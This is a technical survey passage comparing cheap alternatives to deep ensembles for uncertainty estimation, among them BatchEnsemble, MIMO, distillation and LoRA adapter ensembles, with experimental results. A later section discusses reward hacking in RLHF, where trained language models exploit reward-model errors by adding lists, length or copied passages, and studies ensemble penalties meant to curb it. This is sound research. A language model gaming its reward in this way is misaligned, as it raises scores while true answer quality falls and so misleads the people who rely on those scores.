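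MIMO (multi-input multi-output) trains one network that takes M inputs at once and has M outputs, each of which must predict the label of its own, separately chosen input. The network must therefore learn M subnetworks that don't interfere with one another, although none of them is explicitly assigned its own weights. At prediction time, the network receives M copies of the same input and returns M predictions. Because the subnetworks share the capacity of one network, the optimum is usually three or four members, according to Thuy and Benoit. Feeding all the subnetworks the same example more often during training lets them share features, which improves accuracy but makes them more alike.

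Packed-Ensembles, which Laurent and colleagues proposed in 2022, split each layer into M groups of units with no connections between groups. This gives M narrower networks that a computer can run as one. If a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs grows to 2,000 of each and splits into four groups of 500, it needs 4 × 500 × 500 = 1,000,000 weights, as many as the original layer. The spread of the four networks' predictions is then the seed variance of networks half as wide as the original. In the MNIST experiments described earlier, narrower networks disagreed more on the same data, so this spread may differ from that of four full-sized networks.

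With MIMO and Packed-Ensembles, the spread should shrink with more data roughly as it does in a deep ensemble of small networks, because each member has to fit the labels in its own way. The spread can also shrink with BatchEnsemble, since the data train each member's vectors, but sharing W may make the members agree before the data justify it.

### Counting equivalent networks

Ashukha and colleagues introduced the deep ensemble equivalent to compare substitutes. It is the number of independently trained networks a deep ensemble would need to predict as well as the substitute. They measured performance by the log-likelihood of test labels after rescaling each method's confidence using held-out data. Without this rescaling, a method can rank higher merely because its confidence is better adjusted. For example, if deep ensembles of two and three networks score −0.18 and −0.17, a method that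 scores −0.175 has an equivalent of 2.5.

In tests by Ashukha and colleagues on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, most methods had to average dozens of predictions to match a few independent networks. Snapshot ensembles did best among the methods covered here, followed by SWAG, with dropout well behind. On ImageNet, however, adding more snapshots soon stopped improving the results, which the researchers attribute to a poor choice of learning-rate schedule. A single ordinary network did about as well as dropout when both averaged their predictions over randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image.

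These results date from 2020. The score depends only on how good the averaged prediction is on familiar data, so it measures something narrower than its name suggests. The members could agree on everything and still score well if each were a better network than those in the deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10, around 70 snapshots of one wide network scored as equivalent to 100 independent networks. Ashukha and colleagues took this as a hint that the independent networks had not trained for long enough.

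*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann et al., 2023) compared methods on realistic distribution shifts, such as animal photographs from new camera locations and satellite images from later years. For convolutional image networks, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated by a wide margin than methods that explore the region around a single solution, such as SWAG and dropout. On the animal photographs, however, SWAG and dropout were about as accurate as a deep ensemble. Ensembles also tended to lower confidence whether or not it was too high, so they could make a well-calibrated network underconfident. They brought no benefit for fine-tuned language models.

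In the same study, however, SWAG and dropout came closer than the deep ensemble to matching the predictions of a reference posterior, computed by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Critics doubt that this reference represents the true posterior, because separate runs of the sampler disagreed. But if the reference is even roughly right, a method can approximate a posterior better than a deep ensemble does and still predict less well under shift.

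### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of an ensemble of teacher networks. Using the student instead of the ensemble requires fewer weights and forward passes, but all the teachers still have to be trained first.

The simplest student learns only the teachers' average prediction. If three teachers give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the student learns to output 0.7, as it would if all three had given 0.7. It keeps the total uncertainty but loses the spread between the teachers' predictions. Preserving that spread requires either an output that describes a distribution over predictions or several subnetworks, each of which copies one teacher.

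*Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) explains why even students with several subnetworks inherit little disagreement. Students usually learn from the original training images, which the teachers have already fitted almost perfectly. The teachers therefore give nearly identical answers on these images, so the students have hardly any disagreement to copy.

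Their solution is to alter each image slightly before feeding it to the teachers and students. They pick a random combination of class probabilities and change the image in the direction that raises this combination fastest. These changes made the teachers disagree much more, while random noise had almost no effect. The students were BatchEnsembles with four members. The table gives their results on CIFAR-100, with the deep ensemble equivalent in the last column.

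| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teachers | 146.2 million | 82.5% | 4 |
| BatchEnsemble, trained directly | 36.6 million | 80.3% | 1.4 |
| BatchEnsemble, ordinary distillation | 36.6 million | 80.5% | 1.6 |
| BatchEnsemble, distillation on altered images | 36.6 million | 81.9% | 3.3 |

The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the equivalent rose from 1.4 to 2.5. For a BatchEnsemble trained directly, increasing the number of members from four to eight raised the equivalent only from 1.4 to 1.5, so extra members that shared the same weights added very little.

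Neither the teachers nor the CIFAR-100 students had seen images of house numbers. On these images, the students' averaged prediction had an entropy of 2.07 nats, compared with 2.09 for the teachers'. The students therefore matched the teachers' total uncertainty closely, but this entropy doesn't measure how much of the uncertainty came from disagreement. A distilled spread can pass the data test only if the teachers' spread passes it and the student copies that spread accurately. The student isn't trained to copy it on inputs far from the images used for distillation.

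### Is BatchEnsemble an ensemble?

Wen and colleagues reported that BatchEnsemble's accuracy and uncertainty on shifted data were competitive with those of deep ensembles in image classification. Zamyatin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with four members or four dropout passes for each method, and repeated everything with five seeds. In the table, divergence is the mutual information between members, and the unfamiliar images are house numbers.

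| Method | Accuracy | Divergence, CIFAR-10 | Divergence, house numbers | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | – | – | 0.893 | 31.8% |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.884 | 32.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.037 | 0.277 | 0.924 | 19.9% |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.888 | 29.7% |

Disagreement among BatchEnsemble's members was about a twentieth of that among the deep ensemble's, and BatchEnsemble detected house numbers no better than a single network. The AUROCs of BatchEnsemble, dropout and the single network are too close to rank, given how much they varied between seeds.

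However, the detector used the probability of the most likely class, so the AUROC does not test the spread. BatchEnsemble's divergence was tiny, but it rose about fivefold on house numbers, compared with sevenfold for the deep ensemble, so it might rank inputs better than its size suggests. The dropout set-up was also unusual, because the researchers switched units off only after training and the network had not been trained with units missing.

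In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the four BatchEnsemble members almost never predicted different digits, even on corrupted digits or pictures of clothing. Their weights pointed in nearly the same direction. Gillis and Trappenberg's explanation is that all members contribute to the training signal for the shared weights, and this signal overwhelms the small differences between the members' vectors.

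Zamyatin and colleagues also point out that BatchEnsemble can represent only a vanishingly small subset of the weights available to separate networks, because the elementwise ratio between two members' weights must be a matrix of rank 1. This is weak evidence compared with the measured agreement, since a small subset of weights can still produce very different functions.

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and those of Wen and colleagues largely to scale. Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data, while Zamyatin and colleagues trained theirs for 75. The larger networks had better single-model performance, so Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of the reported gain came from capacity. Wen and colleagues did not report how much their ensemble members disagreed, and nobody has yet measured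 this in their exact setting.

The Brier-score identity for ensembles implies that averaging BatchEnsemble's members helps very little if they hardly differ, so any improvement over an ordinary network must come from better individual members. The higher accuracy is useful, but it provides no information about epistemic uncertainty.

A BatchEnsemble's accuracy can fall while its uncertainty estimates improve. Zamyatin and colleagues tested a variant that rescales the entries inside each convolution filter instead of whole channels. Its divergence on house numbers quadrupled to 0.043 and its AUROC was 0.911, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 93.1%.

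### Where the cheap methods did better

Thuy and Benoit tested substitutes on a factory task. They trained small networks of about 81,000 parameters on computer-generated images of five industrial parts, then showed them ten parts that were not in the training set. The resource requirements below are relative to those of one network.

| Method | Members | Accuracy | Training time | Prediction time | Stored parameters |
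|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 97.72% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 98.53% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 8 | 97.15% | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| BatchEnsemble | 8 | 98.65% | 1.85 | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |
| MIMO | 3 | 96.63% | 1.5 | about 1.15 | about 1 |

BatchEnsemble was as accurate as the deep ensemble, and in both, the members disagreed more on the new parts. Snapshots and MIMO were less accurate than a single network. Their total uncertainty also rose on the new parts, but mainly because individual members' predictions became less certain, not because the members disagreed more.

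Thuy and Benoit also tested each method after rejecting predictions with high total uncertainty. Two thirds of the test images showed new parts, on which every prediction was wrong, so accuracy without rejection could not exceed one third. On the most certain predictions alone, accuracy was about 45% for the single network and 65% for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble was more accurate than the deep ensemble at every threshold, and MIMO roughly matched the deep ensemble despite being less accurate on familiar parts. This is an improvement in how useful the uncertainty estimates are, but it comes from total uncertainty and not from the spread alone.

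Results were similar on tabular data, where each example is a row of numbers or categories. TabM, a tabular network that builds on BatchEnsemble, has become one of the strongest methods in accuracy benchmarks, but its developers did not study its uncertainty. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) partly addressed this by comparing ten-member BatchEnsembles with ten-member deep ensembles on five tabular datasets and two time series. BatchEnsemble generally matched the deep ensemble in both accuracy and the quality of its predicted distributions. On census data, it used 7,584 parameters, compared with 46,100 for the deep ensemble and 4,610 for a single network.

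The two methods' spreads could still differ widely. On Californian house prices, both had an epistemic variance of 0.001 on ordinary test data. When Blørstad and colleagues reserved extreme values of two important features for the test set, the variance rose to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble, 0.176 for dropout and 0.386 for the deep ensemble.

The deep ensemble had the largest spread, but BatchEnsemble's spread was a more accurate measure of error. Both methods had a typical error of about 0.18 on the shifted data, or 0.03 when squared. The deep ensemble's spread was about twelve times its squared error, while BatchEnsemble's was about twice. The deep ensemble's error was probably much smaller than its spread because averaging the ten members cancelled much of the scatter between them. Dropout had a typical error of 0.54, and its spread was smaller than its squared error of 0.29.

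BatchEnsemble works on tabular data but fails on photographs. Blørstad and colleagues suggest that this is because convolutional networks already reuse each weight across the whole image, which limits how much the vectors can make members differ. They acknowledge that this cannot explain the result on handwritten digits, which came from a network without convolutions.

The starting values of the vectors may also be part of the answer. Zamyatin and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. In a large layer, this gives the weights of two members a cosine similarity of about 1/1.25² = 0.64 before training, where 1 means the same direction. If every entry is randomly 1 or −1, the similarity is about 0. Wen and colleagues noted that random signs often make members more diverse, and Blørstad and colleagues found no advantage in a more elaborate scheme.

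Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoMETab*, measured how strongly such choices affect the spread. They generalized TabM by giving member k the weights

Wₖ = W ∘ (1 + AₖBₖᵀ)

where 1 is a matrix of ones and AₖBₖᵀ has a rank of at most r, which the user chooses. With r of at least 2, this includes every BatchEnsemble as a special case. The entries of Aₖ and Bₖ start as random draws with a standard deviation that the user also chooses. (Low-rank adapters for language models add a similar product to the shared weights instead of multiplying by it. In tests on three tabular datasets, adding made members much more alike.)

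The new method and TabM had almost the same accuracy on 37 datasets, with average ranks of 2.1 and 2.3 among the methods compared. Choi and colleagues do not treat this difference as evidence that their method is better. But the disagreement between members varied greatly with the two settings. On a physics dataset, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two members was at most 0.0002 at every rank when the starting standard deviation was 0.1. With a standard deviation of 1, it ranged from 0.006 at rank 1 to 0.063 at rank 16. A user could therefore make the reported epistemic uncertainty more than 300 times as large by changing these settings, even with the same training data.

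## Ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained language model

Pretraining a large language model to predict general text takes far more computation than fine-tuning it for a particular task. Engineers who want an ensemble therefore usually start every member from the same pretrained weights and repeat only the fine-tuning. Every member then starts with whatever the model learned in pretraining, including its mistakes.

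### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning still produces a full set of weights for each member. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the pretrained weights W* of a layer fixed and learns a small correction, called an adapter:

W = W* + αBA

For a layer with k inputs and d outputs, B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × k matrix, and α is a fixed scaling factor. If d and k are both 4,096 and the rank r is 8, W* has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536.

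Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained several adapters on one pretrained model and averaged their predictions. The model, LLaMA-13b, took up 25 gigabytes and each adapter 30 megabytes, so five members needed only slightly more storage than one, though each member still needs its own forward pass.

Each member's A starts at random values and its B at zero, so the product BA is zero at first and all members begin with exactly the pretrained model's predictions. In an ordinary ensemble, the members start as different functions, which adds to the ensemble's spread. The members of a LoRA ensemble diverge only because they see the training examples in different orders and have different random values of A, which influence how the weights can move. Wang and colleagues found that either difference alone was enough for an ensemble to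 help, but that the order of the examples contributed more.

The model with two weights shows that this kind of spread does not measure how much the predictions depend on pretraining. Suppose pretraining ends at (3, 1), and fine-tuning uses one example with input (1, 1) and label 10. Ordinary fine-tuning then always leads to (6, 4), so the spread is zero for every input. Now suppose each member adds only a multiple of its own fixed A, which is (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). The members end at (9, 1), (3, 7) and (6, 4), and predict 9, 3 and 6 for the input (1, 0). If pretraining had ended at (0, 4) instead, they would have predicted 6, 0 and 3. Changing only the result of pretraining moves the average from 6 to 3 but leaves the spread the same.

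### How much disagreement remains

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much the spread between language models shrinks when they share part of their training. They used character-level models with up to about 170 million parameters, each trained on 200 bytes of text per parameter. Pairs that shared the first 125 bytes per parameter of training had 25% to 38% as much spread as independently trained pairs. When only adapters were trainable after that point, the figure was 9% to 18%.

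For pairs that continued to train all their weights, the share of spread lost was roughly

0.86 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

The formula gives a 63% reduction in spread for models that separate halfway through training and an 82% reduction for models that separate with a tenth of training left. It fails at the end of training, where it still gives 14% of the spread even though models that separate then are identical and have none. It also covers only continued training on the same kind of text, so it can't predict the spread after fine-tuning on a new task.

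The two adapters had a smaller spread, but their average predicted text worse than a single model that had continued to train all its weights. There was only one pair of adapters per rank at each model size, and the adapters used different optimizer settings, so the low rank may not be the only cause. Rewarding disagreement in pairs that trained all their weights made the spread 2.3 to 2.7 times as large, but the members' individual predictions got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit.

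Researchers still use adapters to estimate epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) treats several adapters as draws from a posterior and computes their mutual information at each token. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) estimates "knowledge" uncertainty from how much five adapters' answers differ. Disagreement between adapters can reflect uncertainty about what to learn from the fine-tuning data. But if the pretraining text contained a false claim about a drug that doesn't appear in the fine-tuning data, all five adapters will probably repeat it.

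### Reward models and penalties for disagreement

Shared mistakes matter most when a training process searches for them, as can happen with reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and it learns from pairs of answers of which people have marked the better one. If two answers to the same prompt have scores R and R′, the usual assumption is that people prefer the first with probability

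1/(1 + e^(−(R − R′)))

Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence keeps the model close to its original behaviour. A simpler method, best-of-n, generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

Both methods favour good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates. With enough optimization, scores can keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization. Penalizing disagreement among several reward models is meant to prevent this, on the assumption that the models overrate different answers.

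Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to Rₖ of an answer:

- mean of the Rᵢ
- minimum of the Rᵢ
- mean of the Rᵢ − λ × variance of the Rᵢ

The table applies them to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
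| Good | 2 | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Overrated by one reward model | 1 | 5.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Overrated by all three | 0 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

Under the mean, the answer that one reward model overrates ranks above the good answer, and both penalties correct this. All three rules rank the worst answer first, because the reward models give it similarly high scores and the penalties barely lower its score.

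Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula, in which β is the weight of the KL penalty:

−β log(average of e^(−Rᵢ/β))

This approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. For intermediate β, it is approximately the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, so λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. The approximation is poor when members disagree strongly. For the answer that one model overrates, the full formula gives 1.49, while the variance-penalized mean gives 0.71, which is lower than any of the three scores. For the answer that all three overrate, both give 3.00.

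The preference formula depends only on differences between scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. If one ensemble member added 10, the variance would be large even though the members' preferences were the same. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Helping or Herding?* and add a small term to the training loss that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

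### Two experiments from 2023

Human judgments are expensive, so Coste and colleagues used the preferences of a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences for 46,000 prompts. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training data. They differed only in the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

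With reward models of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, best-of-n reached a true score about 30% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model. With flipped labels, the improvement was about 75%. Using the ensemble's mean still led to overoptimization in that case, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered its performance considerably.

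The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model's scores as the true measure of quality, so it could not reveal mistakes that the smaller models shared with that model. Ensembles looked like a nearly complete solution under this measure.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The pretraining seed determined both the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text, so differences between models with different pretraining seeds include some data variance.

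All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. To see how they differed on answers selected for a high score, the researchers used one model to pick the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, then scored that summary with the others. The table gives the average scores.

| Parameters | Model that chose | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
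| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Models with the same pretraining as the first model partly shared its overestimate. At the three model sizes, their scores revealed only 27%, 29% and 47% of the gap revealed by models with different pretraining. At 3 billion parameters, two reward models chose the same summary 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they did not.

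The researchers then compared ensembles of five 3-billion-parameter reward models, using a larger reward model as the judge. When a single reward model chose the summary, the judge preferred it to one from the original language model in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed and 90.0% for ensembles whose members differed in pretraining seed. For choosing among 32 answers from a chat assistant, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%, in the same order.

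These ensembles averaged their reward models' scores. With different pretraining seeds, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5% on the summaries and taking the minimum gave 88.3%, both slightly worse than averaging alone. With smaller reward models, these penalties for disagreement sometimes did slightly better than averaging on the summaries. Coste and colleagues got different results with flipped labels, perhaps because they used much smaller reward models and searched through up to 12,500 answers instead of 64.

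In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining seeds also generally did best, but they did not eliminate reward hacking. After an assistant was trained on human preferences for helpful answers, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Training with single members of the ensemble changed the summaries in similar ways, and three of the five members also raised the share of answers with lists to about half. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from the preference data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

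### Reward-model ensembles since then

Later theory supports this more cautious conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the result of optimizing the average of unbiased reward models approaches that of optimizing the true reward as the number of models grows. If the models share a bias, the result converges instead to that of optimizing the biased average.

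Much of the other work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one 1.3-billion-parameter model three scoring layers and found that it did about as well as three complete reward models. That is less surprising if the three complete models also began with the same pretrained weights. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles prevented reward hacking better than ensembles of scoring layers. Other papers look for replacements for ensembles. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes ensembles as too resource-intensive to use while a large language model is training, and proposes a single reward model that predicts an interval for each score.

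*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four kinds of reward model with uncertainty estimates: LoRA ensembles, ensembles of small networks on top of a fixed language model, dropout, and a Bayesian linear scoring layer. The methods' ranking changed with the dataset and model size, and none was consistently best. The choice of pretrained model mattered more than the choice of method. The small networks and the Bayesian layer did much better on a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than on a general language model.

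Starting every member from the same pretrained language model makes sense for accuracy, but every member inherits that model's errors. The comparison could not show whether this matters for reward hacking, because it tested the reward models on fixed pairs of answers and did not train a language model against them.

There is little evidence about the largest current models. The separately pretrained reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues had at most 3 billion parameters, and the LoRA ensembles in *RewardUQ* had at most 4 billion. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. A larger reward model may make fewer mistakes, but these experiments do not show whether its remaining mistakes would differ more between fine-tuning seeds.

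### Calibration and unfamiliar questions

LoRA ensembles have worked better for making a language model's confidence more realistic. Wang and colleagues tested an ensemble of five adapters on six sets of multiple-choice questions, and it was usually both more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter. The benefit could disappear when they stopped training early or kept the predictions close to the pretrained model's, because both keep the members from differing much.

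Zhang, Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison with the newer Llama-3.1-8B in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026). They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Lower values in the table are better. The familiar questions come from six datasets, with models fine-tuned separately on each. Models fine-tuned on elementary science answered the college-level chemistry and physics questions.

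| Method | Familiar questions | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 12.1% | 32.5% | 38.4% |
| One adapter with dropout | 11.2% | 30.9% | 33.1% |
| Ensemble of adapters | 10.2% | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| Gaussian distribution over adapter weights | 4.7% | 14.8% | 12.3% |
| Adapter with randomly masked ranks | 4.1% | 14.6% | 15.5% |

The ensemble improved on a single adapter, especially on the unfamiliar subjects, and was slightly more accurate on the familiar ones. But averaging overconfident members helps only where they disagree, and the two methods that learn a distribution for one adapter, one of which the paper proposes, were much better calibrated than the ensemble.

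Some of the improvement credited to LoRA ensembles may also come from training so few weights. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports that a single model with an adapter was better calibrated in most experiments than an ensemble of 16 models without adapters, and that raising the adapter's rank too far could worsen calibration.

Calibration is measured on the averaged prediction, so none of these results shows that disagreement between adapters can identify unfamiliar questions. Wang and colleagues did test whether ensembles could identify such questions, but they used the ensemble's confidence in its chosen answer rather than disagreement between its members. On two of three shifts between subjects, the AUROC was around 0.5 or lower, no better than guessing. They suspect that detection failed because fine-tuning also improved the answers to the unfamiliar questions, in which case the confidence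 may have been justified.

Ensembles of independently trained language models look more promising. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that such models disagreed more on chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs than on web text, in some cases several times as much. Among the larger public models, disagreement also predicted which passages had the most reducible error better than a single model's entropy did. They estimated this error by treating a stronger language model's predictions as the truth. Their experiments with adapters used only ordinary web text.
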